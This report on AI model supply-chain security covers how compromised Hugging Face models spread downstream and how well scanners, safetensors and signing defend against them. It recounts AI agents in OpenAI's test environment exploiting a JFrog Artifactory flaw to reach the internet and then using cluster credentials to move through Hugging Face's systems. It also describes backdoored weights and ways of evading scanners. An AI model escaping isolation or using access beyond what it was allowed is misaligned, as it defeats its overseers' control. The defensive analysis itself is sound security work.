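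This is a reasonable explanation for the slow response, but a less convincing one for how far the agents got, because the number of failed attempts did not affect what the connector's credential could open. Wiz had also warned Hugging Face in 2024, when it used the metadata service to move through one of the company's clusters and recommended blocking containers from accessing that service. Hugging Face may have done so for the inference service that Wiz tested, but it extended the block to all workloads only after the July intrusion. It also abolished shared tokens for its customers' organisations in 2024, but its own clusters still shared a credential two years later.

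Hugging Face did better in other respects. Its main database was properly isolated, it stopped the intrusion before it knew where the agents came from, and it published its errors in enough detail for others to criticise them. Replicate, SAP and Nvidia also had serious isolation flaws, so Hugging Face may have been no worse prepared than comparable services. But its dataset workers opened files from anyone with an account, so it had more reason than most companies to expect that a worker would eventually run an attacker's code.

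## How does a compromise reach downstream users?

When Hugging Face disables a malicious model, nobody can download it from that page any more. This prevents some of the harm, but it doesn't remove copies that may already be on company servers, inside other people's software or on other platforms, or any new models that developers may have built from it.

### Automatic downloads and saved copies

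Software that requests the newest version of a model receives an attacker's change the next time it downloads the files. Deleting the harmful version makes the next request fail, which may break the software but keeps that version off any new machine. If the publisher restores the clean files instead, the software downloads those automatically.

Many projects don't pin the version of the models they use, so a compromised update could reach them. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scans source code for calls to language models without a fixed version. The tool flagged 381 of 692 open-source projects (55%), and 87% of the warnings in a manually checked sample were correct. But the figure also includes calls to commercial services, where a developer requests a model family by name and the company chooses the version. The tool also reads one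 file at a time, so it can miss a version set elsewhere in the project. The 55% is therefore only a rough guide to how many users of hosting platforms don't pin versions.

Some developers mistakenly think they have pinned a model to a fixed version. The *B615* check in Bandit, a tool that finds security mistakes in Python code, warns about version labels such as "v1.0.0" as well as "main", because a publisher can move either to different files. Only a commit hash prevents this. According to NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry*, the nemo_retriever library keeps a list of models and their hashes, and by default it stops with an error if a model has no hash on the list.

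Deleting a bad version of a model from the platform does not remove the copies in users' local caches. A program pinned to that version can keep loading it from the cache long after the deletion.

Some companies keep a mirror, which is a copy of a model in their own storage. Unit 42 recommends mirrors for sensitive systems, provided the company checks the model first. A mirror protects the company from later attacks on the original, but it also remains in place if the original is removed, so someone at the company has to find and delete it.

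### Packages and container images

A container image is a file that holds a program and the other software it needs. A developer can include a model's files in the image, or include only the model's name and have the program download the model when it starts.

If a container image holds only the model's name, deleting the model from the hosting platform stops new containers from getting it. If the image holds the model's files, every machine that starts the image still gets the bad model, so the developer has to build a clean image and persuade users to switch to it.

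A compromise can also reach users through ordinary software packages that refer to a model by name. Unit 42 found open-source projects whose default settings included model names that an attacker could take over. Someone who installs such a project and accepts the defaults will load a model they didn't choose and may not know about.

### Derivative models

Developers often fine-tune, merge or compress a model and publish the result from their own accounts. Removing the parent model leaves these derivatives online. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) identified 33,870 parent models on Hugging Face, of which 1,612 had been deleted. One of the deleted models was a popular version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which 3,038 references on the site still named.

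The kind of attack determines what a derivative inherits. A backdoor in the weights may survive fine-tuning. Malicious instructions in a pickle file usually won't, because the developer's software loads the model and then writes the new weights to a new file. The developer's computer has run the attacker's code by that point, but people who download the derivative may be safe. An exact copy of the repository is much worse, since it includes everything in the original. Horwitz and colleagues report that users do download popular models and upload them again unchanged.

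A platform that wanted to remove or label every derivative would struggle to find them, because fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have their parent model listed. Horwitz and colleagues tried to infer the missing links from the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative remains closer to its parent than to unrelated models, and a distance of zero indicates an exact copy. To save computation, they compared 100 neurons from each model, and they used upload dates to help decide which model came first. In three model families where they knew the true links, the method recovered between 79% and 85% of them. A platform could use it to list likely derivatives, but the list would miss some and wrongly include other models.

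The missing links also make a parent's download count misleading. For half of the models that had derivatives, the derivatives together had more downloads than the parent.

### Hosted applications

People who use a model through a website or a Hugging Face Space never download it and usually can't tell which model answers them. If the model contains malicious code, that code runs on the operator's server, where it may be able to read what users type. If the model has a backdoor, users receive any answers the backdoor alters.

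Deleting the model from the platform may not affect an application that is already running, because the server has the weights in memory. The application may fail only when it restarts and tries to download them again. Once the operator replaces the model, though, every user of the application is protected at once, which isn't possible when each user has their own copy.

### Platforms that copy from one another

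Kaggle, a Google site for data scientists, offers thousands of models that came from Hugging Face. Unit 42 found that an attacker could have claimed the original addresses of several of these models. Users of Kaggle or of a cloud catalogue could therefore receive a malicious model without visiting Hugging Face.

Whether deletion helps depends on how the second platform gets its files. If it keeps its own copy, as Ollama did with one of the trojan models in November 2026, it has to delete that copy separately. If it fetches the model from Hugging Face each time a customer wants it, deletion should stop the harm. In Unit 42's tests, however, deletion created the danger, because Google's and Microsoft's catalogues kept listing models whose addresses had been abandoned. Google now scans daily and stops customers from deploying these models.

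### How widely do developers use flagged models?

Nguyen and colleagues published the broadest study of these channels in October 2026. They searched GitHub for the exact names of the 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged by January, then used Hugging Face's records to find derivatives and Spaces linked to them.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
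|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Derivative models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A flag often means only that a model is in a format that can run code, so these numbers don't show that 5,040 projects use malicious models. Neither the flagged model with the most references nor the one with the most derivatives is likely to be an attack on its users. The first, with 976 references in 350 repositories, is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The second is YOLO11, an image-recognition model in the account of its developer, Ultralytics.

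Most of the 185 packages are container images from repositories that mention a flagged model. The count may therefore include images that don't contain the model or never load it.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how programs use the models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out tests, and replaced each flagged model's name with the same marker. They then mapped how the marker moved through each program, for example from a variable to a download command and then to a loader. An algorithm looked for arrangements that recurred across projects. This produced 195 distinct patterns, which the researchers sorted into four groups:

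- The program gives the model's name directly to a command that downloads or loads it.
- It saves the name in a variable first.
- It passes the name through a function that the developer wrote.
- It uses the name only if some condition is met.

None of the patterns included a check of who made the model or whether anyone had altered it. The conditions they did include were practical, such as whether the file was already on the disk. This shows that such checks are not normal practice, although the algorithm could have missed checks that a few careful projects make, because it kept only the most common patterns for each machine-learning framework.

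The researchers then looked for places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the danger it was flagged for. They found 554, of which 533 involved formats that can run code on loading. In 272 of these, the program used a command that they considered to have no suitable safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had turned a safeguard off or left out the setting for it. Separately, 48 programs explicitly set trust_remote_code to true.

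Leaving out a setting is not always dangerous. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the main loading command in transformers chooses safetensors whenever the repository offers it, and PyTorch has restricted pickle by default since version 2.6. The 261 cases therefore include both developers who removed a protection and others who may have it by default. The study didn't run any of the programs, so it doesn't show how many would execute harmful code. It also covers only public projects and misses names that a program builds as it runs, so the total number of references must be higher than 21,313.

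### One model's path

Nguyen and colleagues use a model they call distilbert-student to show how far one flagged model can spread. It classifies the sentiment of text as positive or negative, and had more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because its PyTorch file could run code when loaded.

The model's name appeared in 594 places in 449 GitHub repositories, five of which published container images, and 82 Spaces used the model. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, which together had 11,925 downloads, more than half of the downloads for all 419 derivatives in the study.

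One of the five was activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. The researchers treat its container images as evidence that the model has reached production software. The reference to the model is in a Hugging Face plug-in written in TypeScript, a language that doesn't normally open Python's pickle files. The plug-in may only send a request to Hugging Face, which runs the model and returns the answer. If so, the model file was never in the container, and any malicious code in it would run on Hugging Face's machines.

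Only four of the 24 derivatives had moved to safetensors. Hugging Face hadn't scanned most of the 24, but several produced warnings about the functions their pickle files import. The researchers suggest that the vulnerability may have spread from the parent, as the unsafe format certainly did. A derivative that produces a warning doesn't necessarily contain the same instructions as its parent, because fine-tuning normally writes a new file.

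The study says that the scanner had confirmed the model as malicious, but it doesn't describe what the code does or identify a victim. A working password stealer with so many downloads would probably have attracted attention, so the file seems more likely to be unsafe but harmless. Still, anyone who took over the publisher's account could reach many of the same projects.

### Estimating the number of affected systems

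A simple formula gives a sense of how much each protection matters:

```
affected systems = downloads per day
                 × days until detection
                 × share not pinned
                 × share that run the harmful part
```

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an intruder adds malicious code to the pickle file of a model with 100,000 downloads a day, and the platform removes it after two days. Sixty percent of users haven't pinned an earlier version, but most of these load the safetensors file instead, so only 5% of them run the code. The code therefore runs on 100,000 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 6,000 systems.

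Suppose an attacker publishes a new fake model that gets 20 downloads a day and stays online for a month. Half the people who download it run the code, because the attacker designed the page to get them to.

| Case | Downloads per day | Time until detection | Not pinned | Run the harmful part | Affected systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular model | 100,000 | 2 days | 60% | 5% | 6,000 |
| Popular model, more pinning | 100,000 | 2 days | 30% | 5% | 3,000 |
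| Popular model, faster detection | 100,000 | 2 hours | 60% | 5% | 250 |
| Obscure upload | 20 | 30 days | 100% | 50% | 300 |
| Obscure upload, faster detection | 20 | 2 days | 100% | 50% | 20 |

Halving any input halves the number of infections, but some inputs are easier to reduce. Cutting detection time from two days to two hours prevents 96% of infections for the popular model. Pinning alone would prevent as many only if the share of users who don't pin fell from 60% to 2.5%.

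The obscure upload never had a clean version that users could pin, so the table lists all of its users as unprotected. The platform can limit the damage mainly by removing the model quickly, which may be harder because fewer people are looking at it.

The download figures are plausible. The most downloaded model in Friedman's July 2026 snapshot had 255.4 million downloads, which would average about 140,000 a day even if spread over five years. Hugging Face reports that about half of its models have fewer than 200 downloads in total, so the obscure upload, with 600 in a month, already has more than most.

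The formula counts each download as a different system, so the estimate is too high if the same machines download the model repeatedly. This error grows the longer the attack lasts. The formula also leaves out mirrors, container images and derivatives, through which one download can reach many machines.

A backdoor in the weights would raise the last input, the share of users affected, from 5% to nearly 100%, because everyone who loaded the model would have the backdoor, whatever the file format. The popular model would then spread it to 120,000 systems in two days, and it could easily go unnoticed for longer than that. However, most of those systems might never receive an input that triggers it.

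### When many organisations fail together

Relying on a shared supplier can make many companies fail at once, which matters a great deal to society even if the average number of failures stays the same. Imagine 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If their risks are unrelated, about ten fail in a typical year, and more than 30 failures in a year would be extraordinarily rare. If they all depend on one supplier that has a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 fail together in one year out of 100, on average, and none fail in the other 99.

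This is correlated failure, in which many organisations fail together because they share a supplier. It is harder to recover from than an isolated failure because customers can't turn to a competitor that has the same problem, and the specialists who repair computer systems are in demand everywhere at once.

Downloads are concentrated on a few models, so many organisations use the same ones. They may also share more code than they realise. Nguyen and colleagues found that programs built with Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics, diffusers and other frameworks often ended up using the same Hugging Face download functions. A company that uses two frameworks to spread its risk may therefore still depend on one piece of code. The researchers point out that this also makes defence easier, since better protection in those functions would help users of all the frameworks.

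Real failures would probably be less closely linked than in the example of the 1,000 companies. Organisations update at different times, and some have pinned an old version or keep their own copy, so a malicious change wouldn't reach them all at once. But a backdoor triggered by a date would make affected systems misbehave on the same day, even if they had downloaded the model months apart.

### Are attacks on software packages a good comparison?

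Attacks on ordinary software packages are a precedent, since developers also fetch packages by name from a central site, and those packages depend on others. Package attacks can also reach people who use models. Nguyen and colleagues describe a recent attack on the Ultralytics software for running YOLO models. The attacker changed two of its files to run a cryptocurrency miner before any model loaded, so checking the model would not have protected the user.

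Some attacks are weaker when they are delivered through models instead of packages. A package consists of code that the user intends to run, so malicious code in it usually runs too. A safetensors model stores weights rather than code, so the attacker has to find another way to run code.

A bad model can be harder to clean up after than a bad software package. Projects usually list their packages in a manifest, a file that names each one and often its version. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) contrasts this with models, whose role in a program depends on how developers adapt, configure and combine them. A model's name may appear only in a default setting or a line of example code, so a company can't count on finding every model in one list.

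Developers also replace models less often than they replace software libraries. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects. The set of models changed in 406 of 2,814 release steps, about a third as often as the set of libraries. Projects tended to add models and keep the old ones, so a bad model could stay in a project long after developers had forgotten about it. Keeping the same models doesn't protect a project from tampering, though. The study tracked which models a project used, and a project that doesn't pin a model to a fixed version can receive new weights without any change to its code.

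The maintainers of a compromised package can publish a corrected version, and other projects can usually switch to it with little work. Somebody who has fine-tuned a backdoored model can't simply swap in a clean parent model, and may have to repeat the training. Comparing models to packages therefore helps explain how a compromise spreads, but it probably makes recovery look too easy.

### Are users told after a takedown?

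Hugging Face warned users after the break-ins at the platform itself in 2024 and 2026. It is less clear whether the company routinely contacts people who downloaded a malicious model that it later disabled.

Hugging Face has some of the information it would need to warn people who downloaded a compromised model. Its *Publisher Analytics* page describes logs that record the time of each request, the repository, the country, and either a user ID if the person was logged in or an IP address if not. Publishers on the most expensive plan can pay extra for these logs, but Hugging Face irreversibly scrambles the IDs and addresses first. A publisher whose account had been taken over could therefore count the people who downloaded the bad version but couldn't contact them.

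Hugging Face could presumably contact users who were logged in when they downloaded the model, but it would have no email address for the rest. It also can't track copies made after a download. If a company put the model on a mirror or in a container image, Hugging Face's download log shows the company but not its customers. People who got the model from another platform may not appear at all. For a warning to reach everyone, each intermediary would have to pass it on.

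Organisations can also check for themselves whether they downloaded a compromised file. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows administrators how much data each member has downloaded, but it counts only traffic through the platform's delivery network. The local cache on each machine is a better place to search. Hugging Face's specification says the cache normally names each large file after the SHA-256 hash of its contents, so a security team can take the hash from a published report and search every machine for a file with that name. This works even if the attacker's repository has disappeared or another account has published the same file. It may fail on Windows, where the cache sometimes stores files under their ordinary names, so the team would have to compute the hashes itself.

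Tools such as npm audit, pip-audit and GitHub's Dependabot warn developers who use software packages by comparing a project's packages with public lists of known problems, so nobody needs a record of who downloaded what. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. They suggest that Hugging Face's download functions should show a warning, or ask for approval, when a program requests a flagged model. That would cover new downloads, but a program that loads a pinned model from its own disk might never contact the platform and so would miss the warning.

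## How well do scanning, safer formats and signing work?

Most defences act before a user loads a model, because a warning sent after a takedown comes too late for anyone who has already loaded it. A scanner searches a file for dangerous instructions, a safer format cannot contain them, and a signature shows who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since.

### How scanners decide

A pickle file names the Python functions it will call, so a scanner can read the names without running the file. A scanner that uses a denylist flags any file that names a function known to be dangerous, while one that uses an allowlist flags any file that names a function not on its list of those known to be safe.

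*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) explains why neither denylists nor allowlists work well. Python has only a few functions that run code directly, but many functions in popular libraries call them, so a denylist is always incomplete. An allowlist causes false alarms, because every machine-learning library needs its own functions and its developers keep adding more. Some scanners use both lists and warn about functions that appear on neither. The user then has to decide whether the file is safe, and few users know enough to do so.

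*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that Hugging Face runs five scanners. PickleScan, which uses both kinds of list, examines models, as do products from JFrog and Protect AI. ClamAV and VirusTotal look for ordinary malware.

### How many attacks do they catch?

Three studies have measured tools' error rates on large collections of pickle files. Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Pradhan and colleagues created 3,000 malicious files by inserting each of three new types of attack into 1,000 popular models, and compared these with 3,000 harmless files. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, used 92 malicious and 959 harmless models. Each cell below gives the share of malicious files a tool missed, followed by the share of harmless files it flagged or refused to load.

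| Tool | Kellas and colleagues (2025) | Pradhan and colleagues (July 2026) | Qin and colleagues (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (denylist) | 10.7% / 6.3% | 100% / 0% | 8.4% / 4.9% |
| PickleScan (both lists) | – | 100% / 0% | 0% / 28.7% |
| Fickling (allowlist) | – | 0% / 94.5% | 1.2% / 99.5% |
| ModelTracer (runs the file and watches it) | 47.6% / 0% | 10.6% / 0% | – |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0% / 37.7% | 32.0% / 1.8% | – |
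| PickleBall (restricted loader) | 0% / 20.2% | – | – |
| DITTO (uses a language model) | – | – | 0% / 0.7% |

ModelScan's results vary so much because the tests used different attacks. Pradhan and colleagues designed theirs to get past scanners. They also tested scanners on 85 malicious files that another team had collected from Hugging Face, and PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84. Scanners seem to catch most of the attacks people have found on the platform. But this test favors scanners, because an attack that no scanner notices is less likely to be collected.

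An attacker who knows how the scanners work can evade them much more often. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes by which five common software frameworks load pickle data, and existing scanners overlooked 19 of them. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89% of these. They reported the problems to the companies and projects responsible, but the repairs were far from complete. When Pradhan and colleagues later tested 57 of the sample files from Liu's study, PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none, although Fickling and PyTorch's loader caught all 57.

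Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded five malicious models to each of four hosting sites. On Hugging Face, one of their three attack types got past all five scanners. PickleScan marked the other two types as suspicious, but the remaining scanners found nothing wrong. ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner designed for models. OpenCSG had one, but it didn't scan the uploaded files.

PickleScan missed every malicious file in one study and none in another, where it also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless files. The teams probably counted its milder warnings differently. Users who ignore warnings about unfamiliar functions get few false alarms but miss new attacks, and taking every warning seriously has the opposite effect. The second study's 0% miss rate is also too low, because Qin and colleagues left out files that a scanner failed to process. PickleScan could not process any of the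 seven files that tested the overlooked loading routes, so it missed at least 7 of the 92 malicious files.

Published accounts of PyTorch's restricted loader appear to conflict. Pradhan and colleagues report that it blocked every example of two attack types but only 39 of 1,000 examples of the third. Three months later, Qin and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a way to attack PyTorch users by combining functions on the loader's approved list. These statements could both be true if the attack by Pradhan and colleagues relies on more than the approved functions. Their proposed repair suggests that it does, because it makes the loader check the user's Python installation for tampering. The loader is still worth using, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

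### False alarms

Qin and colleagues found 8,859 pickle files that Hugging Face had scanned in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The platform had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers examined all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of the image-recognition model YOLO, which needs a general-purpose Python function that attackers can also misuse.

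The "unsafe" label may be more reliable for obscure uploads, since the study included only repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. But a third of the popular files had a "caution" label, and people who see a warning that often will probably learn to ignore it.

When real attacks are rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can raise many false alarms for each real attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one pickle file in 10,000 is malicious. A scanner that wrongly flags 28.7% of harmless files, as PickleScan did, would raise about 2,870 false alarms for each malicious file. ModelScan's rate of 4.9% would produce about 490, and DITTO's 0.7% about 70. A team could investigate 70 files by hand but could hardly do the same for 2,870.

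DITTO has fewer false alarms because it considers how a file uses a function as well as which function it names. It works in four steps:

1. It lets the normal loading software find the pickle data, so that it examines the same data the user's program would.
2. It works through the instructions, recording the risky ones without carrying them out.
3. It discards routine steps, which shortens the record by almost 90% on average.
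4. It gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether the file is only building a model or doing something else.

DITTO's accuracy depends on which language model it uses. The main test used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano instead, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. In seven of the 20 false alarms over three runs, the language model's explanation described harmless behaviour but its verdict was "likely malicious". An attacker might also be able to mislead the language model with text hidden in the file, but the researchers did only preliminary tests of this. They did not test DITTO on the attacks from *ShadowPickle*.

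DITTO takes about 4.2 seconds per file, roughly 20 times as long as the older scanners. At that speed, one machine would need seven weeks to scan a million files, but a large platform could easily shorten this by using more machines.

### Blocking functions as the file loads

A scanner reports whether a model looks unsafe, but the user decides whether to load it. A restricted loader blocks anything that isn't on its allowlist, but PyTorch's loader uses the same allowlist for every model, so it refuses many harmless models from other libraries.

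PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate allowlist for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which functions its models need, then permits only those. It blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. The analysis takes less than 30 seconds and has to be repeated only when the library changes.

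The restricted loader still failed on some popular models, loading only 15 of 51 from the latest version of YOLO in the test. Kellas and colleagues also warn that attackers may find a way to build an attack from the functions it permits. Scanners have this problem too, but a restricted loader gives attackers far fewer functions to work with.

### What safer formats leave unsolved

Safetensors protects users better than a scanner because its files can't call functions, so nobody has to decide whether a call is harmless. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has also passed independent security audits.

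An attack can still come through the repository's other files or a flaw in the loading software, and the weights may contain a backdoor.

Newer repositories appear to use pickle much less than older ones. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 (929 of 10,023). Kellas and colleagues reported 44.9% for March 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier study included repositories of any age, and many old ones are still popular. The studies also identified pickle files differently. The 929 repositories contained 9,544 pickle files, some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

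Pickle is still in use partly because publishers keep a pickle copy beside the safetensors version for people with older software. Developers who fine-tune a model sometimes add a pickle file that records their training settings, even when the original model had no pickle files. Many popular models also come from publishers who are no longer active and are unlikely to convert them to safetensors.

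Converting a model from pickle to a safer format requires opening the pickle file, so whoever does the conversion takes the risk. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks on services that help users switch to safer formats. An organisation that converts models itself should do it on an isolated machine.

### How model signing works

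Signing protects against changes that a scanner may be unable to recognise, such as an intruder replacing a publisher's weights with different weights in the same format. It relies on hashes, because changing even one byte of a file changes its hash.

The publisher's software hashes every file in the model and writes the results in a list called a manifest. Shortened, and with invented hashes, it might look like this:

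```
config.json           3fa1...
chat_template.jinja   b2e4...
model.safetensors     9c07...
```

The software then signs the manifest with a private key, which only the publisher should have. After downloading the model, the user's software hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. It also checks the signature with the publisher's public key, which anyone may have. If an intruder has changed the chat template, its hash won't match the one in the manifest, and if the intruder has also updated the manifest to match, the signature check will fail.

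*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed the format with companies including Google and Nvidia and released it in June 2025. The signature is in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models. They can sign with their own keys, certificates from their company, or a free service called Sigstore.

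Publishers often lose keys or leave them where others can find them, and Sigstore avoids this by making a new key for each signature. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, the publisher logs in through a company such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for only ten minutes, that links the new key to that identity. The publisher signs the model and no longer needs the private key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected.

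Publishers who check a signature log can notice signatures in their name that they didn't make, but the log doesn't prevent fraud. Browser makers and website owners use similar logs to find fraudulent website certificates. That system began after a break-in at the certificate company DigiNotar in 2011.

Signing is fast, and hashing the files takes nearly all the time. On a powerful machine, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed a 30-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 in about 1.5 seconds. The largest version, with 2,276 gigabytes of files, took 32 minutes, including less than a second for the signature itself. Verifying the model also requires hashing the files, which could be a nuisance for a company that starts many servers at once.

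A signature protects only the files listed in it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes templates and settings after a publisher has signed the weights. The weights still pass the check, but the model behaves differently. Signing every file and verifying them all before use would prevent the attack. The study reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they expect people to want to edit templates and settings.

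### A valid signature on a harmful model

A signature can prove who published a model's files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are safe. If the attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter of May 2026 had signed it under the account name Open-OSS, the signature would have been valid even though the files included a program that stole passwords.

OpenSSF's verification command has users enter the identity they expect the signer to have. It would have returned an error to a user who entered OpenAI's identity, but not to one who copied the identity from the fake page.

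Signing alone also gives users no information about what a model does or how its developer made it, as Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an honest company could train a model on a poisoned dataset and sign it without knowing that it contains a backdoor.

Compressed models create another gap, because the original developer often isn't the one who compressed them. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest intermediary could add a backdoor while compressing a model and then sign the result. That signature and the developer's signature on the original would both be valid, but neither would show that the compressed file was a faithful copy.

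A user could check a compressed model against its original by compressing the original again and comparing the hashes. This kind of check works for ordinary software. The volunteers who maintain Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, can rebuild more than 96% of its packages and get exactly the same files. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded all the information an outsider would need to reproduce its files.

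The missing details are mostly about the computer and software used for compression, which matter because small differences in arithmetic can change the result. For four repositories, the researchers tried to recreate the compressed files from the published descriptions alone and failed each time. When they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. Changing one option when compiling the compression program made the results identical on every machine they tested and barely affected the model's quality, but that option isn't the default.

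Until that changes, a mismatch could mean tampering or just a different computer. An attacker could also alter the original model so that a backdoor appears only after normal compression, as *Mind the Gap* showed in 2025. The recreated file would then match the compressed file exactly, even though both are harmful.

### Who signs, and who checks?

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their changes with personal keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models used the feature. The main repository of Python packages dropped a similar option, partly because few people used it and users couldn't verify many of the signatures.

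Companies have made more progress signing models in their own catalogues. Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when publishers upload them.

Automatic signing would probably reach many more publishers than asking each of them to learn a new tool, but it means relying on the platform. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could confirm publishers' identities to Sigstore, since publishers already log in to the hub. In July 2026, intruders stole a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. If Sigstore had accepted tokens made with that key, the intruders could have signed models in other people's names. The public log would have recorded these signatures, but someone would have had to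 check it to find them.

Signatures also help only if someone verifies them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking them on download is still a manual step, even for Nvidia's signed models. The closest thing to an automatic check is a Kubernetes add-on that verifies a model before a container starts. The software company Red Hat includes it in one of its products, but it works only on containers that an administrator has labelled for checking.

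### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. For an AI system, it might name the base model, the datasets used for fine-tuning and the software that loads the model. CycloneDX, a common format for software bills of materials, has a version for machine learning called ML-BOM.

Lists of the models in each product are mainly useful after an attack, when a company can search them to find which products contain a harmful model. Without these lists, the company has to search its code and machines. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that developers often don't state explicitly which models their software depends on and track these dependencies poorly.

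A bill of materials is reliable only if its publisher is honest and well informed. A dishonest publisher can leave out a dataset, and an honest one may not know that an intermediary altered the base model. A signature shows who made the claims but doesn't verify them. Liu and Tsai also examined a draft internet standard that records the hashes of the original model, the compressed model and the compression tool. These hashes are more useful than a name and version number, but they don't give an outsider enough information to recreate the compressed file.

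Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers publish a short cryptographic commitment to their training data before anyone asks about it. A developer could later prove that a particular item was or wasn't in the committed data, without revealing the rest. This would help once researchers had identified a poisoned document, but it wouldn't help anyone find an unknown one. Proving that a model resulted from the stated training is much harder, and Meiklejohn and colleagues found no way to do so privately that was practical for large models.

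OpenSSF plans to add details such as training data and hardware to its signature format. It is working on this with the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), which has published its own guide to model signing.

### Could the signatures themselves fail?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, the companies named no algorithm and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards agency. These standards are newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027.

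Sigstore's usual signature method, ECDSA P-256, is not one of the post-quantum standards. The statement doesn't reveal whether the weaknesses affect this method, so public information doesn't establish whether model signatures are broken or safe. If someone learned to forge these signatures, users could no longer rely on them to show who published a model. A user who already had the correct hash from a trusted source could still detect a changed file, as long as the hash function remained secure.

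The OpenSSF format allows several kinds of keys and certificates, which should make replacement easier. Publishers would still have to re-sign their models, and users would need software that can check the new signatures.

### What users can do themselves

Pinning a revision takes almost no effort, but someone has to switch to a newer version when the model needs a fix. Pinning also does not fully protect against an intruder inside the platform, who might send a different file for the same revision. The user's software would detect the change only if it compared the file's hash with one obtained earlier.

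Loading an unfamiliar model in a sandbox, an isolated environment without credentials or internet access, limits what malicious code can steal. A test that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model is safe, because malicious code may run only after a certain date or on a certain kind of machine. Keeping the model isolated in normal use is therefore safer than testing it once and moving it to an ordinary server. Isolation is inconvenient for AI agents, which often need internet access and permission to change files.

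An internal mirror protects a company from later break-ins at the public platform, but the program that runs it is complicated and connects to both the company's machines and the internet.

The July 2026 intrusion began with a flaw in such a program. OpenAI confirmed in a statement that its test environment had no direct internet access (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*). The environment obtained software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores copies of outside packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. Willison (2026) points out that the release notes for a repaired version credit OpenAI's staff with finding eight flaws. JFrog published its own account, *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), on 27 July.

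A mirror is still usually better than giving every machine its own connection to the outside. But a company should install security updates for its mirror quickly and limit what the mirror can reach, as it would for any server that faces the internet.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use what they steal. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in public code a month later. Expiry offers less protection while the attacker is still on the machine, because they may be able to request a new token. The agents at Hugging Face did something similar when they requested temporary credentials from the cloud metadata service. Tokens should therefore also have narrow permissions. A server that only downloads models needs a read-only token, which a thief can't use to replace anyone's files.

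### Defences against the three threats

| Defence | Malicious code in an upload | Harmful weights | Platform compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Catches most familiar attacks but misses many designed to avoid it | No protection | Helps only if the intruder adds code the scanner recognises |
| Restricted pickle loader | Blocks most attacks in pickle files and some harmless models | No protection | Blocks most code added to pickle files |
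| Safetensors | Keeps code out of the weights file, but not out of other files | No protection | An intruder can still replace the weights or other files |
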